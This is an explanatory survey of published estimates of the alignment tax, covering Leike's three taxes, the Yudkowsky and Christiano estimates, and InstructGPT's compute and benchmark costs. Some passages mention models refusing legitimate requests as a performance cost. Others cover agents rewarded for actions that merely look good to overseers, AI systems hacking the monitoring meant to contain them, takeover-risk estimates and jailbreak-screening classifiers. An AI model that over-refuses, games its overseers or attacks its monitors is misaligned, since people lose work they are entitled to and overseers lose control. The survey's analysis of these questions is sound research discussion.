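# What aligning advanced AI would cost: published estimates, pledges and spending shares

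## What does it mean to put a number on the cost of alignment?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Language models first go through pretraining, a long stage in which they learn to predict text. A model at this point will continue whatever passage a user types, but it has no settled tendency to help, tell the truth or refuse dangerous requests, so developers add those tendencies afterwards. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they preferred. This work takes staff, money, months and compute (the processing capacity of AI chips), and it can make a model worse at tasks it could do before.

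Researchers, companies and campaigners have put numbers on the cost of alignment, or on how much frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) should spend on it. Nearly all the numbers are percentages, which makes them look more alike than they are. Some are guesses at how much more an aligned system would cost. Others are promises, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give alignment a fifth of the compute it had secured, or demands, such as the call for labs to spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

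### The alignment tax

The extra cost of making an AI system aligned is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, defines it as what a developer must spend to make a system aligned, beyond the cost of an unaligned alternative. The term covers lost performance and extra developer time and compute, as well as money. A lab's total spending on a well-behaved model does not measure the tax, because that total includes what an otherwise equally good unaligned model would have cost.

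With no alignment tax, an aligned system performs exactly as well as an unaligned one, and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a total tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, and the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. LessWrong's entry places reality somewhere in between. The number depends on the unit even at the extremes. A total tax is a 100 percent loss of performance but an infinite percentage of extra cost, because no amount of spending buys an aligned equivalent.

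Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, paying it includes persuading individual developers to bear the cost and helping groups of them coordinate, so that developers who pay don't lose to competitors who don't. Reducing it means either speeding up work on kinds of AI that people already know how to align or making the existing kinds easier to align. Getting developers to pay requires knowing how much they are willing to spend, while reducing the tax requires knowing how large it is. Readers often mistake a published figure for one of these amounts when it measures the other.

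Alignment can also improve a system, in which case the tax is negative. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes "bonuses" as well as taxes, because the larger models it tested coded better when given a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) calls this an "alignment subsidy".

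In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) observes that researchers mostly use "alignment tax" to mean that a model lost some capability, and knows of no earlier mathematical definition. Young's own definition treats each piece of text as a point in a language model's high-dimensional internal space. It assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space and each capability to another, and that alignment training can shift the points by a distance of at most B. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction (itself of length 1) that lies within the space the capability directions span. It runs from 0 to 1, and the most safety a developer can gain while holding every capability fixed is B√(1 − τ). The developer gets the full gain at τ = 0, half of it at τ = 0.75, and none at τ = 1. The result is exact, but it depends on the assumption that models store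 safety and capabilities as straight-line directions, and it doesn't measure the money or time alignment takes.

### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, then leading alignment work at OpenAI, divided the costs of alignment into performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Later papers have adopted his division, including *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which is about using language models for programming. Kokotajlo's earlier *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) made a similar distinction, saying that an AI system can compete on performance, cost and date.

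A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. If the aligned model scores lower on a task than the unaligned one, the difference is the tax on that task. Developers usually measure it with standard tests before and after alignment training. Leike proposed measuring how much extra compute the aligned model needs at inference, the stage when a trained model answers requests, to match the unaligned model's score. The tax is that extra compute as a percentage, which is easier to convert into money than a difference in test scores.

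Leike gave two examples using best-of-n, a technique in which the model writes n answers to a question and a selection step keeps the best one. In the first, the aligned model matches the unaligned one only if it always writes two answers. Every request then takes twice the compute, so the tax is 100 percent. In the second, the aligned model needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest. Leike multiplied 4 by 10 percent and called this a 40 percent tax, but a reader pointed out the mistake. The hard tenth takes 4 × 10 = 40 percent of the original compute and the other nine tenths take 90 percent, which makes 130 percent in all and a tax of 30 percent.

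In general, running best-of-n on a fraction f of tasks adds f × (n − 1) to the bill, because the unaligned model would have written one answer anyway. Leike counted only the additional answer in the first example but all four answers in the second. The error is small, but it shows how easy it is to confuse extra cost with total cost, even just after defining the terms.

The measure also works only if more attempts can recover the performance lost to alignment. If a model always refuses a legitimate request, four attempts will not help. Leike gives a roughly similar example of a performance tax outside the standard tests. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses, and less restricted rivals were more widely adopted. He called this a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

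Development taxes are what a lab spends on researchers' time, compute, training software and people to judge answers in order to align a model before release. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that RLHF made better at following instructions, was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's own development cost. He thought most of that effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. If so, the percentage depends as much on the model's development cost as on the difficulty of aligning it, and the same alignment work would be a tenth of that percentage for a model that cost ten times as much. Leike expected labs in practice to put larger teams on more expensive models, which would raise the percentage.

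The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. For RLHF, that means collecting prompts and demonstrations, training on the demonstrations, collecting comparisons between answers, training a second model to predict human preferences, training the main model against it, and evaluating the result. The steps run largely in sequence, and most need debugging. Labs get faster as they reuse data and code, but Leike warned against assuming that this speed-up will continue, because at some point more capable models will need different techniques, especially once people struggle to judge whether an answer is right.

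The three taxes are measured in different units (compute per answer, money and months), and there is no fixed way to convert between them. A lab could spend another three months on training and report a lower performance tax, even though the total cost had perhaps gone up.

### Four kinds of published figure

The figures in public debate are of four kinds. An *estimate* is a claim about how much it takes to align some system, and is the only kind presented as a cost. A *pledge* is a company's promise to spend a given amount. A *demand* is a claim about what somebody else ought to spend. A *record* is an account of what a company spent.

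In one of Leike's scenarios, a single discovery would solve alignment for every future system. Making it costs X dollars, and humanity could raise at most Y dollars for it before it is too late. What matters then is whether Y is greater than X. Estimates are guesses at X. Pledges, demands and spending records relate to Y, because they describe what a company has offered, what critics think it should offer, and what it has spent so far. The share of its budget that a lab spends doesn't by itself show whether the money is enough, since 30 percent could fall far short of X and 2 percent could exceed it.

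A demand may rest on an estimate, which is then worth examining if it has been published. It may instead be a bargaining position, or a round fraction that is easy to remember.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, defines the "alignment burden" as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a stated safety target, which consists of a test and a tolerated failure rate. The definition works well as a checklist for whether a spending record can count as a cost. Without the target, the amount is only a spending figure. A lab that reports the share of compute it gave to safety, without saying what level of safety that compute achieved or whether less would have been enough, has not reported a cost in this sense.

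### A percentage of what?

A lab's safety share depends on what it is a share of, which headlines tend to leave out. A hypothetical lab might use 60 units of compute to serve customers and 40 for research and training, with 4 of those 40 going to safety. Safety would then get 4 percent of all compute but 10 percent of the compute for research and training. If the lab's safety researchers work mostly by reading, arguing and running small experiments, their share of the staff could be higher than either percentage, and their share of the budget could be different again.

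Some writers also divide safety spending by capability spending, the money that goes into making models more capable, instead of by the total. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses "safety tax" in this sense, so a 10 percent tax means safety spending equal to 10 percent of capability spending. If t is that ratio, safety's share of the two combined is t / (1 + t). The ratio and the share are close when t is small but differ widely when it is large. A 10 percent tax is a share of about 9 percent, while a 100 percent tax is a share of 50 percent.

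| Safety spending as a ratio to capability spending | Safety's share of the two together |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 1,000% | 90.9% |

A demand that a third of research money go to safety is a 50 percent tax on Cotton-Barratt's scale, if all research counts as either safety or capabilities work.

A very large tax on a very small base can still be affordable. Leike imagined AI systems doing alignment research that, before any tax, cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget. If alignment made those systems 1,000 percent more expensive to run, the research would cost 11 percent of the original budget, or 10 percent of the enlarged total. The same expense can therefore be described as "1,000 percent" or "11 percent", and someone could choose between them to alarm or reassure readers.

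The size of a compute pledge also depends on when the lab's compute is measured. A lab can promise a share of the compute it holds on a given date, as OpenAI did, or a share of the compute it uses each year. Suppose a lab uses 100 units in the first year and triples its compute annually, for a total of 4,000 units over four years. Setting aside 20 percent of the first year's amount in each of the four years would come to 80 units, or 2 percent of the total. Setting aside 20 percent of each year's compute would come to 800 units.

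Any single percentage also assumes that the tax stays constant as the technology improves, but it may change. Cotton-Barratt contrasts problems that can be solved once, such as buildings burning down, which fire-resistant materials largely solved, with problems such as computer security, where each advance opens new lines of attack and defenders have to keep spending. Most technologies involve both kinds, and he expects the required tax typically to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower, permanent level. The height of the peak matters most. If the tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, he thinks coordination should be fairly easy, but if safety needs 1,000 times as much spending as capabilities, very serious coordination would be required. A figure measured before the peak would be accurate at the time but badly misleading about the tax required later.

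Canale expresses the same worry as a formula, in which the burden for a given risk grows as N^α, where N is the model's size or capability. If the lab's budget grows in proportion to N, the share needed for alignment falls when α is below 1 and rises when α is above 1. In Canale's illustrative examples, a model ten times larger needs about 5 times the alignment effort if α = 0.7, which halves the share, and about 32 times the effort if α = 1.5, which triples it. These exponents come from a toy model and are not forecasts, but they show that we can infer little about the next generation of models from a safety share measured on the current one.

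A lab's reported safety share also depends on who decides what counts as safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is hard to classify because it makes a model less likely to produce harmful text and also turns an unwieldy text predictor into something people will pay for. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to base models of similar size. A lab that counts RLHF as safety will report a larger safety share than one that counts the same work as product development.

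Researchers also draw the line in different places. Commenting on Christiano's (2019) talk *AI alignment landscape*, which divides up the work of making AI go well, the researcher Rohin Shah noted that its overview applied the tax to alignment (whether a system is trying to do what people want) and not to competence (whether it succeeds). On that reading, much reliability testing falls outside the tax. Askell and colleagues, who include helpfulness in their definition alongside honesty and harmlessness, conceded that all three criteria are at least somewhat subjective. They concluded that whoever deploys an AI has to answer for how they define alignment and how far they have achieved it. When a lab publishes the share of its spending that goes to safety, the lab itself has decided what counts as safety.

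## What figures have researchers given for the size of the cost?

Few researchers have estimated the cost of aligning advanced AI, and most of those who have did so in blog posts, forum comments or conversations with each other. None of them had a superhuman system to measure, so they reasoned from other kinds of engineering, work on weaker models, or a general sense of how hard the problem looks. They gave their estimates in years, compute or shares of a budget.

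### Yudkowsky's 50 percent

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) gave one of the earliest figures, an estimate of the extra time alignment would take. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers tend to be pessimistic about alignment. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, both trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. One cuts every possible corner and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25 percent chance of success. Yudkowsky claimed the careful project would normally need "at least 50% longer serial time", or "two years longer, whichever is less". Serial time is the time taken by steps that must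 follow one another, so hiring more people doesn't shorten it.

The words "whichever is less" weaken the claim for long projects. If the corner-cutting project takes two years, the careful one needs at least one more. Once the corner-cutting project takes four years or longer, the minimum stays at two extra years. If it takes ten years, Yudkowsky claimed only that the careful project needs at least two more, which is 20 percent. A project with a 30 percent chance of success would count as careful, and he gave no figure for one aiming for a 95 percent chance.

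He was writing for readers who already accepted that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, but who doubted that aligning it would add much development time. He argued from other kinds of engineering, where he thought that strong demands for safety, or for reliability in conditions that nobody can test beforehand, usually add at least 50 percent to development time. Engineers have to check a space probe with extraordinary care, for example, because they can't correct it after launch. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. NASA has written nearly bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons probably need at least 50 percent longer to operate on people than they would need for equally complex operations on large plants if killing a tenth of the plants were acceptable.

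Yudkowsky then listed what might slow down an AGI project in particular. The team would have to build monitoring tools, and perhaps a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. People would have to approve the system's major actions, which would limit its speed to theirs. The team would also do by hand some of the work that a reckless project could leave to a self-improving AI. Since nobody would know beforehand which part would fail, the team would have to over-engineer all of them. He thought his conclusion didn't depend on this list, because any concrete plan would include burdensome precautions, and one of them would turn out to take 500 percent more work.

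The estimate rests on analogy and judgement. Yudkowsky didn't compare the schedules of actual projects, and some of his analogies concern money or labour more than calendar time. NASA's hundredfold cost per line, for example, doesn't show how much later the software was ready. He also chose fields in which safety has stayed expensive, whereas Cotton-Barratt gives examples of cheap, lasting solutions, such as fire-resistant building materials and the error-correcting codes that protect signals from noise. A list of analogies can't settle whether alignment is more like rocketry or signal transmission, which is the question in dispute.

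Yudkowsky's appeal to ordinary software projects is harder to dismiss. He asked whether a project manager could add a mission-critical feature that affects every part of a program, and make it highly reliable, in only 10 percent more time than a rival who dropped the feature and cut corners. He also recalled an old experiment in which students' best-case and average-case predictions were indistinguishable, and actual results were usually slightly worse than their worst-case predictions. This is a good reason to raise any forecast, but it doesn't show by how much. Yudkowsky called the 50 percent figure an "extremely probable and normal working premise" and ended by asking what he was missing. Others who share his outlook argue that a safety-conscious group would need more than a year's lead over its rivals, partly because alignment adds development time.

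### Christiano's range, from 0.1 to 1,000 percent

Christiano has argued that the tax could be close to zero. In an early essay he aimed for a modest fixed overhead that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task or the capability of the AI. His example was an approval-directed agent, an AI trained to take the actions its overseers would rate most highly. Good ratings are expensive, because people might spend several hours evaluating a decision that the AI made in a minute, and send hundreds of queries to AI assistants as capable as the one they are judging. But the developer needs ratings only as training data. The trained agent acts without consulting anyone, so the tax at inference is zero.

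Christiano proposed to cut the remaining cost, that of training, by sampling. The agent gets an easily measured reward R in every trial, such as the amount of money it earned. In a small fraction ε of trials, the overseers also work out a proper rating A, and the agent gets an additional reward of (A − R)/ε. Its average reward is then R + ε × (A − R)/ε = A, so it learns from the proper rating even though the developer rarely pays for one. If a rating costs 100 times as much as an ordinary trial, and the developer buys one for every 1,000 trials, training costs rise by 10 percent. However, the method adds noise because it multiplies each correction by 1/ε, or 1,000 in this example, so it works well only if R is already close to A.

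Christiano thought the same approach might make inefficient alignment methods usable. If developers could build an aligned system a tenth as efficient as its unaligned counterpart, they could use it as the overseer and train an efficient system from its ratings. The alignment tax on the final product would then be small.

All of this depends on what the overseers can find out. Christiano's condition was that the rating the agent expects for an action, given any evidence it has, must equal the action's real value to people. If the agent can foresee a harm that the overseers would miss even with all their assistants, training rewards it for actions that merely look good. The method would still add little overhead but would no longer produce an aligned system. Christiano thought the condition was a realistic goal but admitted that it was far from obvious.

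In a forum comment, he gave a wide range of figures in reply to someone who expected strong trade-offs between safety and performance. Aligned systems might take 1,000 percent more work to build, or 10 percent, or 0.1 percent, and he didn't see why it should be obvious that the answer was nearer 100 percent than 1 percent. For the cost of running them, he found an extra 1,000 percent and an extra 0.1 percent both quite plausible. He guessed that the overhead is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the cost of the system and so shrinks as a share of it. He knew of several obstructions that might make this guess wrong. Similar ones had seemed surmountable before, but he thought that one eventually might not be. A critic later quoted him as having "become more pessimistic" after thinking one problem through more carefully.

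This range is too wide to be much use for planning, but with it Christiano replied directly to Yudkowsky, accepting that aligning a system costs something but denying that anyone had shown the cost to be large. He suspected that society coordinates well enough for things to turn out all right if aligned AI were 10 percent more expensive, or maybe even twice as expensive. He still recommended aiming for no overhead, because he expected many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies to prove completely impractical.

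In December 2022 Christiano, by then at the Alignment Research Center, talked with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment, about how much companies would invest in alignment. Christiano expected it to receive 5 to 50 percent of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent. If the risks looked significant but subtle, Christiano expected concern about them to delay AI by three to six months. In his median "doomy" case the delay was one to two years, and he thought institutions and politics would make anything longer hard to achieve.

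These are forecasts of what people will pay, and neither man claimed that the money would be enough. Christiano said that companies could put 30 percent of their resources into alignment and use them ineffectively. Alfour thought that funders struggle to tell which research is useful, and that it is hard to separate spending on alignment from spending on public relations after a small accident. Christiano predicted that Alfour would say many investments weren't real alignment work, and Alfour agreed. Some of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about what counts as alignment spending.

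### Leike's figures from OpenAI

Leike, who led the work on InstructGPT, guessed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that it cost 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 cost to develop. This is the nearest thing to data among the early estimates, though he called it "pretty rough" and gave no breakdown. It excludes the search for an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became. Leike thought that finding such a method, if one exists, would be a one-time development cost of AGI and should not be charged to today's models. Applying the 5 to 20 percent to a superhuman system therefore leaves out what may be the largest cost.

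Leike's timings are firmer because they describe things that happened. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and when Leike wrote, the team could produce a pretty good model within three. Nine months would be 50 percent of an 18-month project, and three months would be 50 percent of a six-month one, so by Yudkowsky's measure the time tax on language models fell quickly after the first attempt. The comparison is loose because OpenAI did this work after pretraining a model that posed no danger of taking over the world, while Yudkowsky had in mind precautions that slow down every stage of building one that does. Leike also expected the gains to run out, because evaluating more capable models would require help from AI, and the tools for doing that well were still in development.

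Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers who reach a model over the internet can easily switch to another, so a company whose model costs 10 percent more could lose many of them in the long run. Leike cited no sales data for this threshold, and his own evidence showed that alignment training had clearly improved one product. On average, people preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had examples to follow. The 10 percent worry applies only to measures that make a model worse for customers, for example by causing it to refuse legitimate requests.

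Leike and Christiano give very different answers on whether a 10 percent tax matters, mainly because they make different assumptions about competitors. Leike describes a market in which rivals don't pay the tax, while Christiano describes a society that can get most developers to pay it. If everyone pays the same 10 percent, nobody loses customers to a cheaper rival.

AI systems that do alignment research don't have to win customers, so Leike thought a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for them. In his example, a 1,000 percent tax raises the cost of alignment work from 1 percent of a model's development cost to 11 percent, because the tax adds ten times the original cost. Whether anyone can afford that depends on how much alignment work there was to begin with.

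| Alignment work before the tax, as a share of the model's development cost | With a 10% tax | With a 1,000% tax | With a 10,000% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 11% | 101% |
| 10% | 11% | 110% | 1,010% |

If alignment makes up 1 percent of a model's cost, a tax of roughly 100 times makes it as expensive as the rest of the model, and at 10 percent, a tax of roughly ten times is enough. Leike chose the 1 percent figure for illustration and had no estimate of how much alignment work a new model would need.

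He added the condition that the performance tax on the next generation of models must not be much higher than the tax on the current one, or the taxes will compound. For example, if the work would cost 1 percent of each model's development budget without any tax, and the cost multiplied by 11 with each generation, it would be 11 percent for the first generation and 121 percent for the second.

A hundredfold tax is easier to bear if a single discovery would solve alignment for good. Suppose humanity could raise $1 trillion and the research would cost $1 billion before the tax. The tax would raise the cost to $100 billion, which is still affordable. Humanity couldn't afford the same tax on research that originally cost $20 billion, because the total would be $2 trillion. Leike argued that the size of the tax determines whether humanity can afford the research only when the original cost is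 already fairly close to the limit.

### Can anyone rule out a doubling?

An essay on the EA Forum defines the alignment tax as the number of years humanity would take to build aligned AGI if it refused to build any AGI until it was more than 95 percent confident of its safety, divided by the number of years AGI will take in the world as it is. A ratio of 2 means that aligned AGI takes twice as long. The author was 60 percent confident that the essay's claims were largely correct.

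The author then translated the attitudes of several groups into this ratio. Machine learning researchers who dismiss the problem imply a tax of about 1. Frontier labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind, which treat the problem as real but tractable, imply 1.1 to 1.5. Many researchers at institutions such as MIRI put significant weight on 2 or more, with some chance of much more. These numbers are the author's own interpretation of each group's views.

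The argument for taking a doubling of the cost seriously is that these groups disagree because they picture AI differently, and little direct evidence supports any of the pictures. The author traced Yudkowsky's pessimism to rules of thumb about how training can go wrong and how suddenly progress can come, with natural selection as the main example. The essay calls much of the uncertainty "Knightian", meaning that nobody can attach reliable probabilities to it. Under that kind of uncertainty, there is no good reason to exclude a doubling, but that doesn't make one likely, and there is no good reason to exclude an added cost of 5 percent either.

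The ratio also depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. Suppose humanity needs 12 years to build an AGI that it can be 95 percent sure of. If AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, the tax is 1.2. If it would otherwise arrive in four, the tax is 3, even though alignment is just as hard. Someone who expects AGI soon should therefore report a higher tax than someone who expects it late, even if they agree about the research that remains. The 95 percent bar is also far above Yudkowsky's 25 percent, so a ratio of 1.5 on this scale does not mean the same thing as his figure of 50 percent more time.

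The author thought that finding out how hard alignment is could be much easier than solving it. Researchers could turn each camp's intuitions into predictions about current models, or try to produce specific failures, such as deception, in small models. If they learned that alignment was intractable for the next 50 years or so, the only option left would be to stop AGI development. One commenter said that Anthropic, a frontier lab, seemed instead to be solving the easy parts of alignment first, moving on to harder parts, and judging the difficulty from the rate of progress. The commenter doubted this would work, because getting language models to say nice things may have very little to do with the hard problems.

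Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who writes about AI risk, is more hopeful about what a small budget could achieve. He thinks humanity has "a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover" even if the groups working on the problem hardly grow and nobody makes a surprising discovery. If he is right, spending little more than the field already does would give some chance of success, though one far below 95 percent.

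### Risk levels and budgets in recent estimates

Yudkowsky's 25 percent and the essay's 95 percent show that a figure for the cost means little unless it is tied to a level of safety. *Safety tax functions*, by Cotton-Barratt, accounts for this by drawing the cost as a set of contours, each showing how much safety investment would keep the risk within a given tolerance as a technology grows more powerful. The contours lie close together for well-understood engineering problems, where a little more spending makes the technology much safer, but they may lie far apart for AI, since we may have little idea how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt thought the safety tax would probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, but he didn't estimate how high the peak would be.

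*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) gives figures for something similar. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be misaligned. His plans assume different levels of political support for safety, and therefore different amounts of time to work on it. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive safety work while AI develops slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety. In Plan D, a small team works with limited compute inside a company that mostly doesn't care about safety.

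He tentatively estimated that the risk of AI systems taking over would be about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under Plan A, a cut of 84 percent. So even a decade of concerted work would leave the risk slightly above the 5 percent accepted in the EA Forum essay. These are a specialist's judgements, and he has since revised them and now expects a smaller reduction. They also don't show how much an extra year would help, because Plan A differs from Plan D in the number of people working on safety and in whether governments enforce the rules, as well as in time.

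In *Ten people on the inside*, Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris (2025) considered a pessimistic case, in which about ten people worry about misalignment inside a company that is in a hurry and has little interest in their concerns. The company would reverse any of their measures that used much compute or caused colleagues much trouble. Shlegeris guessed that the group could obtain about 3 percent of the company's compute, and thought that even such small resources could reduce the risk substantially. A colleague who had persuaded him to raise his estimate to 3 percent explained that ten people among about 1,000 researchers would naively get 1 percent, but could probably obtain more because many of their requests, such as monitoring how staff use AI internally, would look reasonable to others too. One reader thought Shlegeris was still far too optimistic about the group's influence.

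Shlegeris later wrote in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* that he had become less keen on relying on small groups using techniques that require little sacrifice, and keener on pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. The model gives a developer a safety budget, the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety, which it uses on the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. As an example, he supposed a measure that reduces usefulness as much as slowing all the developer's staff and compute by 20 percent would. At 80 percent of its former speed, a 12-month project takes 15 months. That 25 percent increase is half of Yudkowsky's minimum for a project of that length.

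Shlegeris also argued that a cost of this kind stops being informative when a company is under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff. The company will choose the measures that satisfy them, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most cheaply, so it could spend a large amount and gain little safety. He didn't expect regulators to fix this by capping the risk, because he expected companies to impose something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover *per year*, and thought that any government which believed this would do something much more drastic than argue over the exact limit. A commenter said cheap measures face another difficulty, because AI systems are getting better at hacking and may be able to attack the monitoring meant to contain them.

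Ozzie Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, suggested that developers could use very expensive safety measures without losing to competitors by reserving them for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that could lead to catastrophe, such as developing frontier models. Most objections to expensive safety measures assume that developers apply them to everything their AI does. Making 0.1 percent of actions 100 times as expensive would add about 10 percent to the total bill. Doing so for 1 percent of actions would add 99 percent, so the proposal depends heavily on how narrowly developers can confine the dangerous work.

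*Safety tax functions* and Gooen's proposal both assume that safety has a cost. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for aiming for a cost below zero, because companies racing to build powerful AI would then have a commercial reason to choose the safe design. InstructGPT's popularity is some evidence that this can happen with a language model, but weak evidence about superhuman systems, because the people who compared its answers could judge which were better.

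## What has the cost been measured to be on existing models?

Developers have measured parts of the cost of aligning their existing models. They have counted the compute used for alignment training, compared test scores before and after it, and estimated the extra compute needed to check a model while it runs. Most of the figures come from companies measuring their own products.

### InstructGPT

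*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives early figures for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 aligned in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a smaller model to predict the rankings. Finally, with no new human judgements, the researchers used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts to train the main model to give answers that the smaller model scored highly.

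The researchers reported compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second.

| Training run (175 billion parameters) | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating the contractors' answers | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

OpenAI's two alignment runs together used about 1.8 percent as much compute as pretraining. Contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that OpenAI would gain more from spending on alignment than from training larger models, at least for its customers' tasks.

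The 1.8 percent counts only the final training runs. It leaves out the smaller model that predicted the rankings, as well as the experiments. For the imitation step alone, the researchers compared five settings on the largest model, which would have taken about 25 petaflop/s-days if each trial was a full run. Above all, the figure leaves out the work of the contractors who wrote and ranked answers, and of the staff who trained them, wrote their instructions and answered their questions. Ouyang and colleagues said that data collection and compute, including experiments, cost "a fraction" of what OpenAI spent on training GPT-3, but didn't say what fraction. Leike's guess of 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's development cost is roughly three to eleven times the 1.8 percent compute figure. The two percentages have different bases, but if his guess is right, labour and experiments probably cost much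 more than the final runs.

RLHF also made the model worse at some things it could already do. To limit the damage, the researchers mixed text from GPT-3's pretraining data into the reinforcement learning, using eight passages for every training episode. The scores below are for the largest models. They run from 0 to 100, though each test has its own scoring method, and "with examples" means the prompt included a few solved examples.

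| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension), with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about numbers in a passage), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation), with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

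When the prompt included examples, the added text recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without examples, it recovered only about 15 percent of the loss on DROP. The performance tax on DROP for the same aligned model is therefore about 5 percent or about 45 percent of GPT-3's score, depending on the prompt.

The repair took extra compute to process the added text, so OpenAI accepted a higher development tax to get a lower performance tax. The model also lost some of its gains in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent after RLHF alone and 69 percent after RLHF with pretraining text. When the prompt also told the model to say "I have no comment" if it was unsure, the figures were 24, 59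 and 32 percent. The repair barely changed contractors' overall preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a "low-tax" technique, but during training their contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The finished model usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The 1.8 percent therefore doesn't include the cost of training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

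### Performance taxes at different model sizes

At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues tested models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with and without a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. With the prompt, the smaller models did worse on two Python programming tests, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. Models of every size did slightly worse on Lambada, a word-prediction test. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then used RLHF to make models both helpful and harmless, and averaged their scores on a set of language tests. Small models scored lower after RLHF, a tax the paper called "severe". Those with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt had no examples and about the same when it did. Bai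 and colleagues warned that extrapolating from small models to large ones could lead to wrong conclusions.

Later tests on small models also found losses. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) reports that LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, did worse on Lambada and on a broad test of knowledge after reinforcement learning. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) applied one alignment method to two models of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 57.0 to 54.7 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 82.2 to 65.5. The paper describes the loss of reasoning ability as slight, but Qwen lost a fifth of its score. Both models became more truthful. Size can't explain such a large difference between them, and InstructGPT's losses show that a very large model can lose performance too.

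### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Besides alignment training, which changes the model itself, labs run separate programs that screen for dangerous content, and these add to the cost of every request. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One classifier screens what the user writes and another screens the model's answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not discuss.

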